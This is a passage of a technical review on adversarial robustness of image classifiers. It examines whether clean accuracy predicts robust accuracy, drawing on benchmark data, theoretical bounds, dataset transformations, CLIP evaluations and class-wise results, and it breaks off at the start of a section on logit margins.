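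In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed that a change in training can raise clean accuracy and leave robustness almost unchanged. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images whose predicted class could be changed by an attack of just 0.8 gray levels. Weakening the training attack on only those images raised clean accuracy but barely changed robust accuracy, probably because the additional correct predictions had margins too small to survive the full attack. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust.

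### Combining the two groups

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, using 186 RobustBench models in four tracks, each with its own dataset and budget. For each track, the table compares the average clean accuracy of all the models with that of the ten most robust. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between each model and an ordinary one with the same or a similar architecture.

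| Track | Models | Clean accuracy, all | Clean accuracy, ten most robust | Difference from ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8 gray levels | 98 | 87.5% | 93.7% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 on a 0–1 pixel scale | 20 | 91.8% | 93.8% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8 gray levels | 38 | 66.6% | 74.9% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4 gray levels | 30 | 73.1% | 77.9% | −8.5 |

In every track, the most robust models are more accurate than the average adversarially trained model, which agrees with the positive correlation among Ngnawé and colleagues' networks. But adversarially trained models as a group are less accurate than ordinary ones in every track. About half of these comparisons use an ordinary model with a related architecture, because nobody had published an ordinary model's accuracy for the exact one. Among exact matches only, the adversarially trained models are on average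 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate, depending on the track. Compared with the most accurate ordinary model for each dataset, whatever its architecture, they are on average 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate.

Bunzel compared only clean accuracy, so robustness figures for ordinary models have to come from another source. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack at 8 gray levels. The next table adds this model to the six adversarially trained networks of the same architecture from Ngnawé and colleagues.

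| WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 2019 | 87.1% | 54.9% | 37% |
| Adversarially trained, 2021 | 87.3% | 60.7% | 30% |
| Adversarially trained, 2022 | 88.6% | 61.0% | 31% |
| Adversarially trained, 2023 (first) | 92.2% | 67.7% | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, 2023 (second) | 92.4% | 67.3% | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, 2023 (third) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 32% |
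| Ordinarily trained | 94.8% | 0% | 100% |

For the six adversarially trained networks, the Spearman correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.77. Adding the ordinary network lowers it to 0.11, and adding a second ordinary network with the same accuracies would lower it to −0.25.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, which always has the same sign as the ordinary correlation. For a pool made up of two groups,

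covariance in the pool = average covariance within the groups + p(1 − p) × ΔA × ΔR,

where p is the share of models in the first group, ΔA is the difference between the groups' average clean accuracies, and ΔR is the difference between their average robust accuracies. The average within the groups counts each group in proportion to its size.

The covariance between accuracy and robustness is about +37 for Ngnawé and colleagues' 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Suppose we add 19 ordinary networks, all with the same figures as the one in the table. Their own covariance is zero because they don't vary, so the average within the groups falls to 18.5. The ordinary networks are 8.8 points more accurate than the original 19 on average and 52.1 points less robust, so the second term is 0.25 × 8.8 × (−52.1), or about −115. The covariance of the combined pool is then about −96. The gap in robustness is so large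 that adding just two ordinary networks to the original 19 would make the covariance negative.

The two signs reflect different changes to the models. Better architectures and more data help an adversarially trained network classify both unaltered and attacked images. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but leaves many of the images the network still classifies correctly more than 8 gray levels from the decision boundary. Of the seven WideResNets, the one with the highest clean accuracy is the only one that misclassifies every image under attack. Theorists disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training is unavoidable.

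## Does theory tie the clean error rate to adversarial vulnerability?

A theorem can cover every possible model, while measurements can only compare models that somebody has built. Theorists have looked for a link between clean errors and adversarial vulnerability in the geometry of high-dimensional space, the features that classifiers use and the amount of training data. Each of their proofs assumes a particular kind of data, and real images often don't fit the assumption.

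### Why a few errors can be close to almost every input

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task simple enough to analyze exactly. The classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions.

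Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error depends on where the errors are, and it is greatest when they form a single cap, like the ice around one of the Earth's poles. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches only 11 degrees from the pole, so most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so almost all points are close to the equator. To hold 1% of them, the cap has to come down to a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104, which leaves a typical point only about 0.10 away from it. For an error rate e in n dimensions, the average distance is at most about

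Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − e) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share e of a bell curve above it. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the limit, from 0.104 to 0.213. For comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.4 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training set sizes. They used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error at various stages of training. The distance was always close to the theoretical limit for the network's error rate, whether the network was small or had eight layers and 29 million parameters. On this task, clean accuracy was an excellent predictor of robustness.

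The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and one of the architectures could achieve this. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if each coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. Training on an unlimited supply of points produced a perfect network. With a million training points, well over half the coefficients were outside that range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high offset others that are too low. An attacker can instead move the point toward the axes with the worst coefficients.

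*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends this kind of bound to other distributions, including bell curves stretched by different amounts in different directions. The stretching matters because real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed two hypothetical regions of errors for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first contains 1% of the digits but lies an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so the error rate alone does not force errors to be that close. The second region lies along a direction in which the digits barely vary. It contains only 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance from them is 0.084. A model with the second region's errors would be far more accurate than one with the first's, and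 far easier to attack.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that leaves open whether models can be robust on real images.

### Data that fill a cube or a ball

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, derived a related bound for images whose pixel values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Such images fill a cube evenly. If a region A takes up at least half of the cube, then the share of the cube within an ℓ2 distance ε of A is at least

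Φ(ε√(2π) + Φ⁻¹(share of the cube in A)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations.

Suppose the cube is divided into ten equally common classes and a classifier gets every point right. For any one class, the other nine take up 90% of the cube, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With a budget of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1.25 + 1.28) = 0.9944, so at most 0.56% of the cube is in that class and more than 0.5 away from all the others. Over ten classes this adds up to at most 5.6%, so an attacker can change the answer for at least 94% of inputs. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 32-by-32 color image moves each value by about two gray levels.

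For data that fill a ball of radius 1, the bound becomes stricter as dimensions increase. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 color image, perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.09 are enough to change the predicted class of at least 97% of inputs.

These figures apply to a classifier with perfect clean accuracy, whereas the sphere theorem requires a classifier that makes some errors. Evenly spread data leave no gaps between classes, so a small change can turn an input into a member of another class. The perfect classifier labels the new input correctly, but the changed label counts as a successful attack under the test. Most points in the cube look like noise, so photographs of cats and trucks do not fill the space between the two classes in this way.

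Ding and colleagues acknowledged that natural images are not evenly spread, and they showed how much this matters by training a model on a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Their training method also computes a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate under attack, called the provable robust error. The model's clean accuracy was 97.65%, an error rate of 2.35%, and its provable robust error was 3.00%. No attack within the budget could therefore raise its error rate by more than 0.65 percentage points.

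The training budget was an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, which includes every change with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 or less. By the formula, if ten equally common classes fill the cube, an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 is enough to flip at least 79% of a perfect classifier's answers. The rounded digits avoid this because every pixel is either 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel past 0.5, so a model could undo the attack by rounding the pixels again. On the original digits, which contain gray pixels, the same training method guaranteed only an error rate of at most 37.70%.

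### Many weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the most accurate classifiers are necessarily easy to attack. The label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only slightly on the label's side of zero.

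Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, more often than the reliable feature does.

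An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature toward the wrong label. For an input labelled +1, the typical average of these features moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of the classifier that relies on this average falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The tiny shifts add up while the noise averages out, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of the panda example. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate both with and without the attack.

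A cleverer combination of the features doesn't avoid the problem. Among 1,000 typical inputs, the reliable feature is right for 950 and wrong for 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten errors, so it must get at least 40 of the 50 exceptions right, which means trusting the weak features over the reliable one. But an attacker can make any of the 950 ordinary inputs look like an exception from the other class. The classifier then trusts the weak features again, this time wrongly, on at least 80% of them. At most 190 of the 1,000 inputs remain correctly classified. In general, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e on this task:

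| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, under slightly stricter conditions, ordinary training gives a standard kind of linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the first feature.

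They found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little connection to the label, while adversarial training did not. A classifier given ordinary training on only the most informative pixels was fairly robust. Adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it easier to attack.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that, for models whose loss is linear in the features, the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness comes entirely from features that are both useful and easy for an attacker to reverse.

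### Are the classes too close together?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that standard image datasets don't force this choice. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image from a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to gray levels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones.

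| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, classes 54 gray levels apart would allow a classifier to withstand changes of almost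 27, more than three times the usual limit for attacks.

Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such gap. Nearly identical inputs can have different labels, because the bell curves for the two labels overlap and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. Their limit also applies only when the attacker can shift each weak feature by at least the distance between its averages for the two labels. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods.

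Yang and colleagues' measurements are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Two unrelated photographs will almost always differ greatly at some pixel, and one such pixel is enough for a large ℓ∞ distance. Ding and colleagues used ℓ2 distance to compare classes for this reason. The proof also requires the distances to hold for every image the classifier could be given, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but they could measure only the images in the datasets.

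More importantly, building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every possible member of each class, whereas a real classifier has to learn from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates the difference with a family of artificial tasks in which the sign of one coordinate gives the label, so a simple learner can always reach perfect clean accuracy by using that coordinate. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for each task, but it has to use other coordinates. The rule that connects them to the label varies from task to task, so a learner has to infer it from examples.

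Yang and colleagues' own networks had this difficulty. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the model's output when an attacker alters the input. It correctly classified 91% of attacked training images but only 49% of attacked test images. Its clean accuracy was 84%, compared with 94% for an ordinary network that had 0% accuracy on attacked images.

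They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorized details. On SVHN, this raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both could not have improved if the network had already been at an unavoidable limit. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and with two other robust training methods, dropout raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

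Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for a dataset, current models may still get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse. Training the models to ignore those features would then lower their accuracy until they learned better ones.

### How much more data does robustness need?

If an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, more data might help. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) calculated how much more data a robust model needs in a very simple case, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

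Each input has one informative direction, which determines the answer, and d nuisance directions, which are unrelated to it. The variance in the informative direction is γ times that in any nuisance direction. The learner isn't given the informative direction, so it builds a linear predictor by adding weighted copies of n training inputs. Their informative parts reinforce one another, but some of their nuisance parts remain. If the predictor gives the informative direction its correct weight, the remaining nuisance part has a squared length of at least d/(γ²n).

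A new random input rarely lines up with the residue, which therefore adds only d/(γ²n) to the average squared error. An attacker can line up the whole change with it. If the budget allows an average change of c per direction, in the root-mean-square sense, the total ℓ2 length of the change is c√d. The prediction can then shift by

c√d × √(d/(γ²n)) = cd/(γ√n).

A low clean error requires a number of examples on the order of d/γ². Keeping the attacker's shift below a tolerance τ requires about c²d²/(γ²τ²). When the tolerance is demanding enough for the second number to be the larger, the ratio between them is

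c²d/τ².

Ranade and Sahai give an example with d = 50,000 and γ = 100, so d/γ² is 5. The correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. With 500 training inputs, a predictor with the correct weight has an average squared error of 0.01, but an attacker with c = 0.1 can shift its prediction by 2.2. Limiting the shift to 0.5 takes 10,000 training inputs, or 2,000 times d/γ².

The ratio grows with d because the budget is an average change of 0.1 per direction, which allows a longer total change when there are more directions. If the budget instead fixes the total length at L, the ratio becomes L²/τ², which does not depend on d. The calculation also assumes that the training inputs' nuisance parts have equal length and are at right angles to one another, which is possible only if n is no greater than d. It covers only linear predictors and squared error, so the ratio can't be applied directly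 to the accuracy of an image classifier.

Even in this model, a predictor with lower clean error can be more sensitive to attack. With the same 500 training inputs, the smallest linear predictor that fits every training answer exactly gives the informative direction only half its correct weight. Its clean error is 0.25, about 25 times that of the correctly weighted predictor, but an attacker can shift its prediction by only 1.1, half as far as the correctly weighted predictor's. Adding data reduces both clean error and sensitivity, while increasing the weight toward its correct value reduces clean error but raises sensitivity.

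### A ceiling does not rank models

The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Tsipras and colleagues each give an upper bound on robustness at a given clean accuracy, but no lower bound. Proving from clean accuracy alone that model A is more robust than model B would require a lower bound for A that is higher than the upper bound for B.

On the spheres, the upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error rises from 0.104 to 0.138 as the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. A model with the lower error rate could still have an average distance below 0.104 if its errors were scattered over the sphere. Clean accuracy ranked the trained networks well only because they all came close to the bound. The experiments showed that they did, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

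In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the highest possible robust accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises above 95%, but less accurate models are not always more robust. The table compares three classifiers on the version of the task with 10,000 weak features and an attack budget of 0.06.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,600 weak features | 88.5% | 11.5% |
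| Reliable feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of all 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Among classifiers that average weak features, more accuracy means less robustness. But a developer who replaces the first classifier with the second gains both.

Yang and colleagues' result raises the upper limit on robust accuracy to 100% for any dataset whose classes are far enough apart, whatever the clean accuracy. This is no reason to expect the more accurate of two trained networks to be more robust as well.

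## Why can two tasks with equal clean accuracy differ in robustness?

Two tasks can have the same number of classes and the same best possible clean accuracy but differ in how their inputs are arranged in space. Ding and colleagues showed in 2019 that this arrangement alone can determine whether an accurate classifier is robust.

### Rearranging the inputs

Their example uses the same evenly spread images as their cube theorem, with d pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. The label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, so a classifier that checks this pixel is always right. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε succeeds only when the first pixel is within ε of 0.5, which happens in a fraction 2ε of the images. For 28-by-28 images, which have 784 pixels, and ε = 0.1, that is 20%.

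Ding and colleagues then move every image to a new place, using an invertible map so that no information is lost. Images whose first pixel was above 0.5 go to the region where all the pixel values add up to more than d/2, and the rest go to the other half. A classifier can still be perfect, by adding up the pixels. But every pixel now affects the answer, and the attacker can push all of them in the same direction. The attack succeeds on a share of the images of at least

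1 − 1/(4dε²),

which is 96.8% for the same 784 pixels and budget.

The true share is even higher, because the sum of 784 such pixels has a standard deviation of about 8 and the attacker can shift it by 78. The average margin rises from 0.25 to about 6.4, but the gain rises from 1 to 784, so the average flip budget falls from 0.25 to 0.008.

The proof assumes that the images still fill the cube evenly after the move. A map with this property exists because each region takes up half the cube, but it may send neighboring images far apart. Without the assumption, an invertible map could instead make the task easier to defend. If it squeezed first-pixel values above 0.5 into the range from 0.9 to 1, and the others into the range from 0 to 0.1, no change of 0.1 would flip the answer.

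### Retraining on altered images

To test this on real images, Ding and colleagues made new versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that people would still label the same way. They trained and tested separate networks on each version, so the results don't reflect a model's difficulty with unfamiliar images.

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Ding and colleagues smoothed the digits by blurring each image and keeping the brighter of the original and blurred values at every pixel, which adds gray edges to the strokes. Wider blurs add more gray. Ding and colleagues also used a version with every pixel rounded to black or white.

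CIFAR-10 has many middling values, so they did the opposite and pushed these toward the extremes. At saturation level p, a value x between 0 and 1 becomes

½ + ½ × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull values toward the middle, and an infinite level turns every value into 0 or 1. At level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. An attacker then has to change that value by about 104 gray levels to bring it down to the midpoint, instead of about 26.

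The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 (77 gray levels) on MNIST and by up to 8 gray levels on CIFAR-10. The last three columns describe adversarially trained networks.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 4% |
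| MNIST, blur width 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% | 9% |
| MNIST, blur width 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite level | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0% |

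Between the original CIFAR-10 and level 16, an ordinary network loses only 2.1 points of clean accuracy, while an adversarially trained network gains 36.2 points of robust accuracy. Those figures come from differently trained networks, but the networks compared at levels 4 and 8 were both trained adversarially. Both have a clean accuracy of 80.4%, yet the attack overturns 20% of the correct answers at level 4 and only 3% at level 8. Beyond level 16, the ordinary network's clean accuracy falls sharply, probably because the images lose information.

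Adversarial training has become much more effective since 2019, so the gap between versions may now be different.

Saturating photographs before classifying them would not be a defense, because an attacker could alter the photograph before it is saturated. In these tests the attacker altered the image after saturation. If an attacker first raises a pixel in the photograph from 0.49 to 0.51, a change of 5 gray levels, saturation at level 16 then enlarges that change to 156 levels.

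### Brightness and clothing

A much milder change also affected robustness. Gamma correction, a standard way to adjust exposure, raises every pixel value to a power γ. A γ of 0.6 brightens the image, turning a value of 0.25 into 0.44, while a γ of 1.4 darkens it, turning 0.25 into 0.14. Ding and colleagues retrained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 made with five values of γ from 0.6 to 1.4. Clean accuracy hardly changed with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with adversarial training. A developer who tests a training method on bright photographs may therefore misjudge its robustness on dark ones.

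In another comparison, the task with lower clean accuracy was more robust. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing, to make a second dataset of outlines in which every pixel is black or white.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
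| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines of the same images | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information, so an ordinary network makes more mistakes on them. But an attacker can't easily change the information that remains, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by only about one point.

### Which explanations hold up?

Ding and colleagues first checked whether saturated images are more robust because they leave the attacker less room, and found that this explains little of the difference. A pixel value already at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction, which halves its range. When all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are at an extreme, the volume of allowed changes is smaller by a factor of almost 2^3,000 than for the average original image. But letting attackers go below 0 and above 255 barely reduced robust accuracy, which fell from 43.2% to 43.0%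 on the original images and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the fully saturated ones.

Next they considered the distance between classes. For each image, they averaged the ℓ2 distances to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, and then averaged the smallest tenth of these results within each class. Versions with larger distances were generally more robust. To see whether distance was the cause, they reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white MNIST digits until the distance matched that of smoothed digits. At that distance, 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

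The distance between images with different labels may still matter when datasets differ more widely. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained six networks on two-class tasks from seven radiology datasets and four datasets of ordinary images. They measured each dataset's "label sharpness", which is 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels in a sample of 1,000. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for the radiology datasets, where a healthy scan and a cancerous one may differ only by a small tumor. Networks trained on datasets with higher label sharpness were easier to attack. But networks trained on radiology images also tended to have lower clean accuracy than those trained on comparable ordinary images, so the study doesn't compare tasks with equal clean accuracy.

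The remaining possible explanations were the size of the network and the amount of training data. On the original CIFAR-10, making an adversarially trained network four times as wide raised its clean accuracy from 78.4% to 85.4% but lowered its robust accuracy from 45.5% to 43.2%. The wider network withstood attacks on 90.3% of its training images, so it was large enough to fit them robustly, but this robustness did not generalize to new images. At saturation level 16, a network of the same width had a robust accuracy of 99.9% on training images and 79.4% on test images. It misclassified nearly all the same test images without an attack as it did under attack.

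Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving with more training images, while on MNIST it stopped improving at about 27,000 images. These results suggest that the arrangement of the data affects how many examples a network needs to learn a robust rule. However, Ding and colleagues found no single property of a dataset that predicts how robust a model trained on it will be.

### One pretrained model, many tasks

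Ding and colleagues trained a separate network for every dataset, but developers now often use a single pretrained model for many tasks. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions. It classifies an image by finding the class description that fits the image best, so it can take on a new task without further training.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, attacked CLIP on 15 datasets with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of one gray level. They then adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and repeated the attack. The table shows the results for five of the datasets.

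| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | Original CLIP, robust | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 10.6% | 86.5% | 68.4% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 87.4% | 3.8% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 87.1% | 22.0% | 86.8% | 74.1% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 83.8% | 6.9% | 70.3% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 4.9% | 62.8% | 41.9% |

The original CLIP is almost equally accurate on Oxford Pets and Caltech-101, but under attack it is still correct nearly six times as often on Caltech-101. One likely reason is that the pet breeds resemble each other much more than the objects in Caltech-101 do. Fine-tuning narrows the gap in robust accuracy from 18 points to 6. It also leaves the model more accurate on Food-101 than on CIFAR-100 but less robust.

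Clean accuracy is still a good rough guide across all 15 datasets. Spearman correlations calculated from Dong and colleagues' figures for the original CLIP are 0.86 between clean and robust accuracy and −0.83 between clean accuracy and attack success. For the fine-tuned model, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.81. Using headroom instead of clean accuracy changes the original CLIP's correlation with attack success only slightly, from −0.83 to −0.86. Clean accuracy ranges from about 20% to 97% across these tasks, so the ranking can be broadly right even if tasks with similar accuracy are in the wrong order.

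The correlation is less reliable when the classes stay the same and the style of the images changes. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that CLIP has 62.1% clean accuracy and 1.1% robust accuracy under PGD on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, its clean accuracy is only 39.7%, but its robust accuracy is 5.0%. Like the clothing outlines, the sketches are harder to classify and harder to attack, in this case without any retraining.

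CLIP's weakest results in Dong and colleagues' test include those on PCAM, a set of microscope images of tissue, and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Its robust accuracy on both is below 0.1%. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that its robust training method also helped less on these two datasets than on others, and attributes this to overlapping classes and to images unlike those CLIP was trained on. PCAM also has only two classes, so CLIP's clean accuracy of 52.3% there is barely better than guessing.

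Although the task affects robustness, developers can still compare models. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared pretrained networks on ImageNet and on other tasks, training only a new final layer for each task. Networks that were more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable on the other tasks. A robustness test on one task may therefore help developers choose a model for another, even if it can't predict how many answers an attacker will change there.

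### Classes within one dataset

Robustness also differs between the classes of a single dataset, even when the network, training and attack are the same. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the ten equally sized classes of CIFAR-10 in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. The table shows five of these classes for a WideResNet under PGD at 8 gray levels. The last three columns describe the adversarially trained version.

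| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 95.4% | 90.6% | 59.3% | 35% |
| Frog | 95.0% | 87.6% | 39.1% | 55% |
| Deer | 93.8% | 82.6% | 24.5% | 70% |
| Dog | 91.0% | 73.8% | 38.4% | 48% |
| Cat | 90.0% | 75.4% | 22.8% | 70% |

Ordinary training gives almost the same clean accuracy for horses and frogs, but after adversarial training their robust accuracy differs by 20 points. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy differs by less than two points between cats and dogs, while its robust accuracy differs by almost 16. The network also has higher clean accuracy on deer than on dogs, but lower robust accuracy. On SVHN, a smaller adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of about 87% on each of the digits 5, 6 and 7, but robust accuracies of 42.9%, 37.4% and 44.8%.

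As with CLIP's tasks, clean accuracy predicts the overall robustness ranking better than you would expect from these pairs. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the adversarially trained WideResNet's clean and robust accuracy have a Spearman correlation of 0.88.

The same classes tend to be weak whatever the defense. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested four defenses against five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. Cats were the least robust class and automobiles the most robust in all 20 combinations. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) estimated robustness from the models' confidence instead of attacking them. Cats scored lowest in 13 of 17 defended models, and dogs in the other four. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the images.

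Tian and colleagues also recorded which wrong answers the attacks produced. Most were classes similar to the correct one, such as dog for cat, or 8 for 6 among the house numbers. In STL-10, another set of photographs, attacks almost never made the network label a dog as a truck. A similar class gives the attacker a nearby target, even if the network rarely confuses the two classes on unaltered images.

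How widely a class's images vary also matters. Xu and colleagues analyzed two classes that follow bell curves, one more spread out than the other. Suppose inputs lie along a line, where the compact class has mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The boundary with the fewest clean errors is at −0.78. If an attacker can move each input by 1.5, the boundary with the fewest errors under attack is at −0.08.

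| Boundary | Compact class, clean error | Compact class, error under attack | Spread-out class, clean error | Spread-out class, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 (ordinary training) | 1.3% | 23.4% | 3.0% | 12.8% |
| −0.08 (adversarial training) | 0.2% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 21.5% |

With ordinary training, the compact class has fewer clean errors but almost twice as many errors under attack. Its center is 2.2 from the boundary, and few of its inputs are much farther away. The spread-out class has more inputs on the wrong side of the boundary, but also many too far from it for the attacker to flip.

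Adversarial training moves the boundary toward the spread-out class. This lowers the average error under attack from 18.1% to 14.6% but doubles the spread-out class's clean error. Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the clean error by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 points for cats.

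## Do larger logit margins mean that inputs are harder to attack?

Computing the logit margin takes only one ordinary run of the model, so developers would like to use it in place of an attack. There is good evidence, at least for adversarially trained networks, that the margin can identify the inputs to a single model whose predictions an attacker can change most easily. There is only poor evidence that it can show which of several models or tasks is the most robust, and some results suggest that larger margins go with lower robustness.

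### Ranking inputs within one model

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its logit margins put inputs in the same order as its input margins. Formally, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

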